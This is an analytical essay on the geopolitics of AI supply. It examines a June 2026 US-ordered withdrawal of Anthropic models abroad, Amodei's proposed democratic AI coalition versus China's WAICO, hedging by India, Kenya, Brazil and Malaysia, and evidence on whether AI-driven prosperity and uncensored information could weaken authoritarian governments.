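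The interruption lasted 19 days, or about 5% of a year. Cloud-computing contracts commonly promise 99.9% availability, which allows about nine hours of downtime a year. A company that used Fable 5 to draft documents could probably have managed with another model for that long, but a hospital or power company that had built its systems around Fable 5 would have had a much harder time.

A data centre in the customer's own country would not have solved the problem. Abu Dhabi's officials use OpenAI's models on chips inside the UAE, which helps keep their data in the country. But OpenAI would have to obey an order like the one to Anthropic wherever the chips were. A country could be sure of keeping a model only if it held the weights, which Chinese developers offer for download for many of their models.

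Amodei addressed the G7 leaders on 17 June, while both models were still off, and asked for cooperation on access to frontier models. Altman said at the lunch that the technology's future must be shaped by "people, democratic institutions and society as a whole". PYMNTS compares the proposed coalition to a NATO for AI, but NATO members have a treaty, while Anthropic's foreign customers had contracts that a letter from Washington could override. The press accounts give no sign that either man proposed a guarantee against another withdrawal. In an essay earlier that month, Amodei proposed sharing chips but made no similar commitment for models.

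### Trade, aid and a share in the gains

"Sharing the benefits" of AI could mean commercial exports, aid, or a share in the gains. In a commercial export, the buyer pays and the seller keeps the profit. With aid, the supplier or its government covers the cost. A share in the gains is a claim on the wealth AI creates, such as part of AI companies' profits, and it becomes more valuable as AI does.

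In 2024 Amodei described the coalition as distributing AI's benefits to more and more countries, which suggests a share in the gains or at least generous aid. By June 2026 his proposals had moved closer to trade. He wants to spread the benefits through trade and regulatory policy, such as faster approval of medicines. When he writes that coalition members should "freely share" chips, he probably means without export restrictions rather than free of charge. He proposes redistribution within each country, including taxes on AI companies to pay for income support, but between countries he proposes only to coordinate such policies.

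| Offer | Who pays | What is asked in return | Who has joined | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition | Not stated | Joint chip controls, safety rules and safeguards against repression | Nobody yet | A share in the gains in 2024, closer to trade in 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | The buyer | Security measures in exchange for larger allowances | Withdrawn before it applied | Commercial export |
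| American AI Exports Program | The buyer, perhaps with an American loan | Purchase of a package without Chinese technology | 33 groups of sellers; it supports OpenAI's agreement with Chile | Commercial export |
| OpenAI for Countries | Partner governments, OpenAI and local investors | Investment in Stargate, under the 2025 terms | Partners include the UAE and Chile | Mostly commercial export |
| Gulf chip deals | Gulf states and American companies | Security controls; the UAE also cuts AI ties with China | The UAE and Qatar, among others | Commercial export |
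| Pax Silica | Each member | Cooperation on supply chains | 24 countries, and the EU | Trade cooperation |

In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation committed $50 million in funding, technology and support to bring AI to 1,000 primary health clinics in Africa, starting in Rwanda. By comparison, the first phase of Stargate UAE will cost $30 billion.

Commercial exports can still do a lot of good. A clinic that pays a few dollars for an AI diagnosis may save a life, and the patient's gain is far larger than OpenAI's profit. If competition keeps prices low, most of AI's benefits could reach people this way without any government giving them away. But people who can't afford even a low price would miss out, and sales alone don't replace the income of workers abroad who lose their jobs to American AI.

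So far, countries have obtained a direct share in the companies' profits mainly by buying stakes in them. Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a new OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion in November 2026 (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Poorer countries, whose growth was central to Amodei's 2024 essay, cannot afford stakes of that size.

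## How the Global South and non-aligned states have responded

Most of the countries that Amodei's coalition would still need to attract are in the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Many are non-aligned, meaning they avoid committing to either the American or the Chinese side. Their governments have rarely turned down American AI. They buy it, but they also use Chinese models, sign declarations with both powers and spend modest sums on their own models.

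### What China offers

In July 2025, three days after the White House published its own AI plan, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. It called for shared open-source projects, help for developing countries with data centres and power supplies, and a central role for the United Nations. Li also warned against technological monopolies and announced a Chinese-led international body for AI, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*.

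That body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), was founded a year later. Representatives of 29 countries, including Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members by early August. They include Russia, Iran and Belarus, as well as the democracies Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia. Any state can join. The organisation plans to train people, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work.

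WAICO requires much less of its members than Amodei's coalition would. They don't have to deny anyone chips or renounce AI-powered repression. WAICO is still mostly a plan. It had not settled its leadership in August, and China became the first country to ratify its agreement only in November. That month, 曹 and 孙 (2026) put the number of founding members at 38 in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

In his keynote speech at the Shanghai conference, Xi Jinping (2026, *Full text*) also offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, AI centres with six regional groups such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training offer comes to 1,000 places a year, or about eight for each developing country. By comparison, one Indian company, Tata Consultancy Services, agreed in June to train 50,000 of its own employees on Anthropic's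 Claude.

The more valuable part of the offer comes from Chinese companies, which publish the weights of many strong models for anyone to download. In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) found that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones. At an event in Shanghai, UN Secretary-General António Guterres praised China's open models as valuable for the world, according to Caixin Global (2026). At the same event, Cambodia's prime minister asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries.

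### India

Of the four countries considered here, India has moved closest to the United States. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes the summit as the first in its series to take place in the Global South. The final declaration called for secure and trustworthy AI. Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, supported it, but it contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

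On the summit's last day India also signed Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. The Carnegie Endowment notes that India's absence from the original declaration two months earlier had worried some Indians. GCC Business News' *India joins Pax Silica Initiative at India AI Impact Summit 2026* reports that the two governments also planned to cooperate on data centres and access to advanced processors.

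Then in June, Washington made Anthropic withdraw its two best models from foreign users. India was Anthropic's second-largest market, and the Tata agreement was one day old. The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes how Indian business leaders reacted. Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of the software company Infosys, wanted the government to spend about $5 billion a year on Indian AI. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, thought India should use smaller open models, including Chinese ones.

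The Indian government chose to negotiate. Within two weeks it announced that the United States had assured it that India would not abruptly lose access to advanced AI, according to a Times of India report collected in OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026). India was also not among the five friendly countries that faced new chip licence requirements in November. This may be because of its ties with Washington, or because Chinese firms rent fewer chips in India than in Southeast Asia.

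India's programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of about $1.25 billion and had deployed around 38,000 AI chips by June. By comparison, the November deal with Qatar, a country of about 3 million people, allows imports of up to 300,000 chips. According to Outlook Business, the Indian government has picked 12 companies to build general-purpose models. One of them, Sarvam, released two open models at the February summit, both far less capable than the models Anthropic had to withdraw. The larger has 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

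India could keep running Sarvam's models if Washington cut off access to American ones. But ThePrint points out that India imports all its AI chips, so it would still depend on foreign suppliers to train new models.

India has stayed out of WAICO. It has a border dispute with China, and its rival Pakistan is a founding member. An opinion article in The Week (2026) criticised this "self-imposed absence" from new AI alliances. India still works with China through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies whose summit it hosted in September. In one document in May, BRICS ministers congratulated India on its summit and acknowledged the Shanghai conference, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*.

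### Kenya

Kenya has far less money to spend. It signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026, and the Chinese company Huawei had already built its national data centre at Konza, near Nairobi, with a Chinese loan. In May 2024, during President William Ruto's visit to Washington, the American company Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion investment package whose main project was a data centre that would run on geothermal power.

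Kenya's national AI strategy of March 2025 calls for local data and locally built models, but Kenyan developers have so far mostly adapted foreign ones. Jacaranda Health, a Nairobi non-profit, further trained Meta's open Llama model in Swahili to answer questions from pregnant women and new mothers. Downloaded weights let a country do this without a frontier model or a large data centre, and an American order could not take the finished model away.

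However, few Kenyans use AI from any country. Microsoft estimates that 8.7% of working-age Kenyans used generative AI in early 2026, according to iAfrica. For most Kenyans, the cost of data and electricity probably matters more than which country a model comes from.

### Brazil

Brazil's government has been openly suspicious of American technology companies. At the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva said that AI must not be "a privilege for the few" or a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires, according to D'Auria in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. Days later, President Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing, among other reasons, the prosecution of his ally Jair Bolsonaro and Brazilian court orders against American social media platforms.

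Brazil signed the WAICO agreement, and TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, plans to invest more than 200 billion reais (about $37 billion) in a data centre in the state of Ceará. But American companies still supply much of Brazil's cloud computing. In 2024, Microsoft alone promised to invest 14.7 billion reais over three years.

The Brazilian government's July 2024 plan set aside about 23 billion reais over four years, partly for a supercomputer and models in Portuguese. The Brazilian company Maritaca AI built its first model by training Meta's LLaMA further on Portuguese text, much as Jacaranda did with Swahili.

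A CircleID essay called India's decision to join Pax Silica a realignment with troubling consequences for the Global South and for Brazil. If the largest developing democracy makes its own arrangement with Washington, the remaining countries have less bargaining power as a group.

### Malaysia

Malaysia earns money from both American and Chinese companies. American cloud companies have committed billions of dollars to data centres there, many of them in Johor, next to Singapore, and Chinese firms have rented capacity in the same area. The Malaysian company YTL has built a data centre with Nvidia's chips and used it to develop ILMU, a model that understands Malay and local dialects.

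Malaysia's government tries to keep both its American and its Chinese customers. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that a national AI system would run on Huawei's Ascend chips, with 3,000 of them in place by 2026. Washington had warned days earlier that using these chips anywhere might breach American export rules. The government withdrew the statement the next day and described the project as private. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to export American AI chips, which addressed American complaints about smuggling.

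A year later Malaysia joined WAICO. Despite its efforts to satisfy Washington, Malaysia was still subject to the new chip licences of November 2026. Local companies like YTL need these licences but their American competitors don't, which gives the government another reason to want Chinese chips as a reserve.

### Which models people use

American chatbots still dominate worldwide. A RAND study by Wang and Siler-Evans estimated visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot websites. The Chinese share rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It passed 20% in 11 countries, mostly developing countries or ones with close ties to China. By August 2025, however, the American sites had about 93% of visits.

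Counts of web visits leave out anyone who downloads a Chinese model and runs it independently, as Conversable Economist (2026) points out. Among open models, China is well ahead. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that Chinese models' share of the text processed by open models through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. That figure can't show where the models' users live.

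Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) breaks down use by country, based on anonymous data from Microsoft's own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. It estimates that Africans use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere, partly because the chatbot is free and Huawei promotes it. EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world* puts DeepSeek's share at 11% to 14% in parts of Africa, including Ethiopia and Uganda.

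| Place or market | Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 countries | Visits to chatbot websites (Wang and Siler-Evans) | August 2025 | American about 93%, Chinese about 7% |
| Belarus, Cuba, Russia | DeepSeek's market share (Microsoft) | End of 2025 | 56%, 49%, 43% |
| Ethiopia, Uganda | DeepSeek's market share (EMARKETER) | End of 2025 | 11% to 14% |
| North America, Europe | DeepSeek's market share (Microsoft) | End of 2025 | Low |
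| Open models on OpenRouter | Text processed (*The ATOM Report*) | Early 2026 | Chinese over 70% |

DeepSeek's highest shares outside China come from countries where American companies restrict or don't offer their services, so these figures are weak evidence of what people would choose if they had both. The African figures are more informative, but the market is small. Fewer than 8% of working-age Ethiopians and Ugandans used generative AI in early 2026, so a DeepSeek share of 14% would be about one working-age person in a hundred.

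Researchers, who can usually choose freely, also use many Chinese models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined scientific papers that used a single family of models. Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 22% of them, and OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS, in 0.7%. Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-model use, which works out to about 27% of the papers, since more than half used closed models.

The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries is growing, and neither power's offer has yet reversed this. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* puts AI use in the first quarter of 2026 at 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, a gap of 12.1 percentage points, up from 10.6 in the second half of 2025.

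### The United Nations

Developing countries have more votes at the UN than in any other body that discusses AI. In 2024 the United States and China each sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI, and each supported the other's. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and benefits, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027, but neither it nor the panel can make binding rules.

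By then the United States had turned against such projects. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. So most of the allies that an American-led coalition would start with had sided with the developing countries. Guterres also said in July that the UN would soon propose a fund for AI development, and that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined its network for AI training.

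On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, and that it was leading China and everyone else. The next day Altman and Amodei both called for global cooperation on safety standards at the Security Council, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Altman added that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that he wanted governments accountable to their people to shape those decisions.

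A developing country's delegate would have had trouble telling what the United States was offering. The company leaders wanted international rules, but only the US government could agree to them, and the president had just refused. China, by contrast, combined its promises of help with support for the UN. Because UN decisions on AI aren't binding, that support commits China to little, though it may still win goodwill.

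### Public trust

Ordinary people don't seem to share their governments' interest in Chinese leadership. In the spring of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. A median of 55% trusted their own country, and in India 89% did. The survey covered Kenya, Brazil, India and Indonesia but also many European countries, so the medians describe the Global South only roughly.

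The survey took place a year before the United States cut off Anthropic's models, which may have lowered trust in the country since. Even so, the results show American companies with a real advantage over their Chinese competitors. They also suggest that many voters would prefer rules from their own government or from Europe to rules from the United States or China.

Each year, the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks Southeast Asian officials, academics and business people whether their region should side with China or the United States if it had to choose. In 2024, 50.5% picked China, and in 2025, 52.3% picked the United States. The question isn't about AI, but an almost even split gives the region's governments a good reason to avoid choosing.

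### Why governments hesitate to commit

Fear of dependence became much stronger after June 2026. ThePrint compares reliance on American AI to the world's reliance on the dollar, which exposes other countries to American sanctions. It argues that reliance on AI is harder to insure against. A ban on chip sales takes months to hurt because existing chips keep working, whereas a model can disappear overnight. Rich allies worried too. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option". In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), a German member of the European Parliament proposed that the EU pool computing capacity with other middle-sized powers.

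Governments also want control over their citizens' data. In December 2025 Kenya signed an agreement for $1.6 billion of American health aid that included sharing medical data, and its High Court suspended the data-sharing a week later. Medical AI would need this kind of data, so a coalition that offered cures might meet the same resistance. In their 2025 statement, the BRICS leaders called for AI governance that respects sovereignty and works through national rules. Some governments like this language for worse reasons than protecting patients. Iran, for example, can use it to reject foreign criticism of its censorship.

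The American offer looks familiar to countries that remember the Cold War. Indonesia's cabinet fell in 1952 over the terms of American aid, and three years later the country hosted the Bandung conference, where Asian and African governments looked for a path between the two blocs. When the American ambassador welcomed India into Pax Silica, he spoke of "free nations" controlling the century's critical technologies, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit*. India accepted the chips and the partnership but stayed in BRICS.

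Many governments also object to joining a club whose rules they didn't write. Ryan proposes that the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks help set the standards for testing AI. He thinks democracies weaken their claim to legitimacy when they exclude others from writing the rules. His criticism also applies to WAICO, since China proposed it, hosts it and has by far the strongest AI industry among its members. SESEC considers it an open question whether the organisation will allow real pluralism or simply spread Chinese standards.

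### The dependence that comes with Chinese supply

Chinese technology can create dependence too. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of expert comments on the Shanghai conference, that the popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a rare opportunity to make other countries rely on its AI stack. A government that runs a Chinese model on Huawei chips in a data centre built with a Chinese loan has changed suppliers but is still dependent. It may also acquire the surveillance tools that Chinese companies sell.

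Downloaded weights are the exception, because nobody can withdraw them. But they become outdated quickly. Kimi K3, for example, fell in the rankings within about two months. A government that relies on downloaded weights therefore needs Chinese companies to keep publishing their best models. Schaefer says they might stop because rising training costs make it more tempting to charge for access, and because more capable models are more dangerous to release. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies adds that media reports suggest Beijing may restrict foreign access to some open models.

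Xi's speech in July committed China to open source for now, but he made no binding promise, so a developing country has no better guarantee from Beijing than from Washington. The sensible response for a country that can't build frontier models is to use several suppliers and keep copies of any models it can download. India, Kenya, Brazil and Malaysia are doing roughly this, to different degrees.

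### Hedging and the price of loyalty

Political scientists call this behaviour hedging. A state keeps good relations with rival powers so that it loses less if one of them fails or threatens it. Hedging also helps a state bargain. India obtained an assurance from Washington while its business leaders were publicly recommending Chinese models, although nobody has shown that one caused the other. Kazakhstan's president offered at the Shanghai conference to host WAICO's regional office, and his country also takes part in OpenAI's education programme.

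To stop a country from hedging, the coalition would have to compensate it for giving up Chinese AI, and the risk of an American cutoff raises the amount. Suppose that American AI alone is worth 10 a year to the country, Chinese AI alone is worth 6, and the two together are worth 12, because they do many of the same jobs. If American supply were certain, the country would lose 2 a year by giving up Chinese AI. If there is instead a 20% chance each year that Washington cuts off the supply, American AI alone is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, while having both is worth 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 6 = 10.8. The country would then lose 2.8 a year by giving up Chinese AI, and the coalition would have to cover that loss.

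The coalition could instead threaten to withhold American AI from any country that also used China's. With these numbers the country would give in, since 8 is more than 6, but it would refuse if it put the risk of a cut-off above 40%. If powerful AI were worth 100 and China had nothing comparable, the country would give in unless it put the risk above 94%. This supports Amodei's belief that a large lead would give democracies much more influence over other countries than they have today. It also shows why the 19-day withdrawal in June hurt the democracies, because a supplier that might cut off its customers has to offer more to keep them loyal.

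The threat would be hard to enforce in any case. American officials can see a Huawei data centre, but they can't easily tell whether a ministry has downloaded Qwen.

So far, the two camps don't divide into democracies and autocracies. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have joined the Chinese-led WAICO, while the autocratic UAE belongs to the American group, Pax Silica. India has also chosen Pax Silica but remains in BRICS with China. Schaefer doubted in July that WAICO would gain real traction unless a broader range of countries joined, so China isn't winning firm allies either.

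The main problem for the entente strategy is that countries can accept the coalition's offer and keep their ties to its opponents, whereas the strategy relies on each new member to isolate those opponents further. If Kenya can buy from Microsoft and belong to WAICO, its partnership with the United States puts no pressure on China. The American offer could reach every developing country and still leave China with nearly all its partners. The coalition currently has neither benefits that China can't match nor a believable promise not to withdraw them, and it would need both to isolate China.

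## How AI is supposed to weaken authoritarian rule

Few countries are helping to isolate China, so the entente strategy may have to rely more on Amodei's second route to victory, in which authoritarian governments lose control of their people. He set out the idea in 2024 and discussed it again in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

### Three ways AI might help

Amodei begins with prosperity. He expects AI to improve mental health, well-being and education, and says people who have more of all three are less inclined to support authoritarian leaders. He reasons that people want to express themselves once their other needs are met, and that democracy is one way to do so, while authoritarian rule draws support from fear and resentment.

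He also hopes democracies can get around censorship by supplying news and AI services through channels that autocracies can't block or monitor. He thinks democracies probably would not need to spread propaganda, only to counter attacks and let information flow freely.

The third part is an AI adviser modelled on Srđa Popović, who helped lead the Serbian student movement Otpor. Otpor specialised in pranks that made the government look ridiculous. In one, activists painted Milošević's face on a barrel, left it in a shopping street with a bat and invited passers-by to pay a coin to hit it. The police eventually took the barrel away, and people laughed at the photographs. Amodei thinks more intelligence would make someone much better at this kind of work, so an AI could outdo Popović and coach every dissident at once.

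All of this depends on democracies controlling the most powerful AI, since Amodei does not think AI inherently favours freedom. He told Patel that people once hoped social media and the internet would dissolve authoritarian rule, but "it turns out not to". He would still like to try again with AI, knowing how much can go wrong.

In the interview he also imagined giving everyone in an authoritarian country an AI that protects them from surveillance, in conditions where the government could not ban it without losing power. That might happen if, for example, the economy came to depend on people using it. Patel doubted that staying in power takes much intelligence, since North Korea could have far worse AI than everyone else and still have enough to control its people.

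### Hidden discontent and the second protester

Amodei's case for free information rests on an idea from the study of revolutions. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, tried to explain why some major revolutions surprised people. People who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. A government can therefore seem secure when most of its citizens want it gone, and a slight rise in visible opposition can bring it down. The communist governments of Eastern Europe began to fall within months after the paper was published.

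Such citizens lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, which Amodei mentions, the whole crowd can see that the emperor is naked, but each person learns that the others see it too only when a child says so aloud.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) modeled how people act when they watch one another before deciding. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join a protest before that person will. Joining gets safer as the crowd grows, because the police are less likely to arrest any one protester.

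Imagine 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 protests alone. This brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are protesting. Now suppose the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person still protests, but nobody else joins.

In general, if a share r of the crowd is protesting, the share protesting a moment later is F(r), the proportion of people whose threshold is r or lower. The protest stops growing when F(r) = r. The same rule shows how different kinds of information could change the result:

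| Thresholds of the 100 people | What might explain them | Number who protest |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | The starting case | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | One person is slightly more cautious | 1 |
| 0, then 99 people at 2 | News of corruption makes 97 of those people more willing to protest or leaves them as willing as before | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 … 100 | News of arrests makes everyone slightly more cautious | 0 |
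| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99, but nobody sees the first protester | Censors delete the video | 1 |

In the third case, uncensored news has cut the average threshold from about 50 to about 2. Almost everyone would now join a crowd of two, yet the square looks as quiet as before. If one more person became willing to go second, all 100 would protest. Better information can therefore change many minds without any visible effect, until a small event brings everyone out at once. Better information can also help the government when the news is about what happens to protesters, as in the fourth case.

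An AI adviser on a phone would have difficulty creating common knowledge because its conversations are private. A million people could ask it about the same corrupt minister without learning that others had asked. It would have to help them do something in public, as Otpor did with the barrel, or tell each of them how many others were ready to join. People would have to trust that number, and the secret police could also sign up by posing as supporters.

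Real crowds are probably less fragile than those in Granovetter's model. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences in thresholds, presumably because someone occasionally joins before their threshold is reached, so a gap in the thresholds doesn't stop others from joining.

*What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012), a critical essay, observed that models of this kind had become one of the most popular explanations of the Arab Spring, the uprisings that spread through the Middle East from late 2010. Their weakness is that nobody can measure people's thresholds beforehand, so after the event the models can explain either an uprising or the lack of one. A very capable AI might not be much better at predicting uprisings. Amodei himself lists chaotic systems among the things that even the most powerful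 AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people can, and a country close to an uprising may well be such a system.

### Whether prosperity brings democracy

In 1959 the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset showed that richer and better-educated countries were more likely to be democracies. He argued that economic development creates a large middle class that favours moderate politics. The pattern still holds today, though the oil-rich Gulf monarchies are exceptions.

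Getting richer does not necessarily make a country democratic. Norway and Chad differ in history and institutions as well as income, and those differences may explain both their incomes and their politics. *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) therefore compared each country with itself over time, using country fixed effects to remove lasting differences between countries. If income causes democracy, a country should become more democratic when it grows faster than usual. The paper found no such relationship. A second method, which used only changes in income that came from outside causes, also found no effect. The paper concluded that income and democracy had risen together over the past 500 years because some countries had taken a path that led to both.

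Other economists dispute this. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that the method was bound to find no significant effect, and that a small change to it reveals a strong one. In *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis and found significant effects that differed between groups of countries. Higher income seemed to favour democracy in countries that had never been colonies, but not in former colonies, which include most of the poor countries Amodei hopes to enrich.

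In 1997, Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that democracies rarely collapse once they are rich, but that growth does not make a dictatorship more likely to end. If they are right, prosperity from AI would do more to protect existing democracies than to create new ones. China fits their finding, since its income per person has risen more than tenfold since 1990 under one-party rule. South Korea and Taiwan fit Lipset's theory better, because both became democracies in the late 1980s and 1990s after decades of fast growth.

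The growth Amodei hopes for is outside the range of all this evidence. At 20% a year, an economy would grow about sixfold in ten years, and no country has grown that fast for that long without oil. His timetable is also much shorter than the 500 years over which Acemoglu and colleagues think democracy and income developed together.

The source of the growth may also matter. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy, partly because a government that lives on oil revenue need not tax its citizens and so has less reason to bargain with them. The middle class in Lipset's account had influence because the economy needed its work. If AI did most of the work and the government collected the income from data centres, AI wealth could have political effects closer to those of oil.

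Some experimental evidence on education comes from Kenya, where Willa Friedman, Michael Kremer and colleagues followed up a scholarship programme for girls, offered at randomly chosen schools. The programme raised test scores, and years later the young women knew more about politics and were less willing to accept authority. But they weren't more in favour of democracy, and there were signs that they had become more willing to accept political violence. Education seems to have made them more independent, which is bad for a dictator but doesn't necessarily lead to support for democracy.

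Amodei claims only that a better quality of life has promoted democracy "to at least some extent". The evidence is consistent with that claim, but it gives little reason to expect AI-driven growth to change any particular government within ten years.

### Whether people would use free information

The best test of Amodei's second argument took place in Beijing between 2015 and 2017. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, randomly divided 1,800 university students into groups. Some kept the ordinary censored internet, while others received 18 months of free access to software that bypassed the censorship. For the first four months, some of the students also received newsletters about blocked Western news sites, followed by news quizzes that paid about $2.50 each, to encourage them to read those sites.

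Free access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students who got only the software never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked news sites. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that less than 5% used it for foreign news.

Encouragement had a much larger effect. Students who received it went from spending almost no time on the Chinese edition of The New York Times to spending 5.6 minutes a week. American subscribers spend only 12.9 minutes a week on the paper's website. The students kept reading after the payments stopped, and 23% of those newly exposed to foreign news later paid for the software themselves. This suggests that the main obstacle had been students not knowing the news was worth reading, rather than fear.

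What they read changed their views. According to SCCEI, these students reported 21.3% less trust in the Chinese government than students without access and were 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. But they were no more likely to protest. On a combined ranking of knowledge, beliefs and intentions, the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

Information also spread slowly between students. If one student in a dormitory room read about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculated from these figures that China's censorship could survive even if far more students got free access. But if all students also received the encouragement, enough of them would read and talk about sensitive news to inform the whole student population.

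The participants were students at leading universities, who may be more curious or more careful about their careers than most people. The experiment was too small to provoke a government response, but a campaign to encourage every student in China certainly would.

Yang concluded in an interview for the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look." Lantern, which makes software for avoiding censorship, drew a similar lesson from the study and recommends that such tools introduce new users to good censored material. An uncensored AI assistant might lead people to such material without any campaign, since someone using it for chemistry homework could ask about the Tiananmen Square killings in the same conversation.

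China's blocking of Instagram in September 2014 is a precedent. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that many users got software to reach Instagram again, and then visited other blocked sites for the first time. The block backfired because it took away something people already used every day. Few people in China have a similar habit of using American AI, which has never been officially available there. They can use DeepSeek and other capable Chinese assistants legally, so they have little need to look for a foreign one.

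A study of 116 countries by Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya supports Amodei's condition that governments must be unable to censor. Approval of governments fell as people gained access to mobile internet, but only where the internet was uncensored.

### The record of the open internet

When the Arab Spring began, many people in the West credited social media. A Facebook page about Khaled Said, a young man whom Egyptian police had beaten to death, helped launch the protests in Cairo on 25 January 2011. Zeynep Tufekci and Christopher Wilson later surveyed about 1,000 people who had protested in Tahrir Square. About 28% had first heard of the protests on Facebook, and nearly half had first heard of them in face-to-face conversation. Facebook mattered, but mostly as an addition to the ways people already talked to each other.

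The Egyptian government cut off almost all internet access in the country on 28 January 2011. The protests grew anyway, perhaps because people went outside to find out what was happening, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned two weeks later after the army declined to save him. By 2014 a general, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, was president. Libya, Syria and Yemen fell into civil war. Only Tunisia sustained a democracy for several years, until its president suspended parliament in 2021 and began to rule by decree.

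The internet may help people gather without turning them against their rulers. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VK, a Russian social network, during the protests of 2011. A 10% rise in the share of a city's residents on VK increased the number of protesters by 19%, but also increased support for the government. They concluded that VK increased protest mainly by making it easier to coordinate. In Granovetter's terms, it helped people who were willing to protest see that others were willing too.

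Governments then learned to respond. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that about 65% of nonviolent revolutions succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34% in the 2010s, the first decade in which most movements could organise on social media. Chenoweth suspects that the internet made large protests too easy to call, so movements skipped the slow work of building an organisation that could survive arrests, though the internet may not have caused the decline.

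Iran shows the uses and limits of technical tools against censorship. Most Iranian internet users seem to rely on virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a connection so that it can reach blocked sites. The United States has paid for some of the most popular ones through the Open Technology Fund, although the fund had to go to court in March 2025 to keep its funding after President Trump ordered cuts. But a VPN is useless when the government cuts the country off from the global internet, as Iran did in November 2019.

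Satellite internet still works in such a blackout. By the start of 2026, Iranians had smuggled in perhaps 50,000 terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, though owning one was a crime. The government shut down the internet on 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, and its forces killed thousands of people. Starlink users sent videos of the killings abroad, even though the authorities jammed signals and searched houses for dishes. But there was only about one terminal for every 1,800 people, so most Iranians stayed offline, and the protests did not bring down the government.

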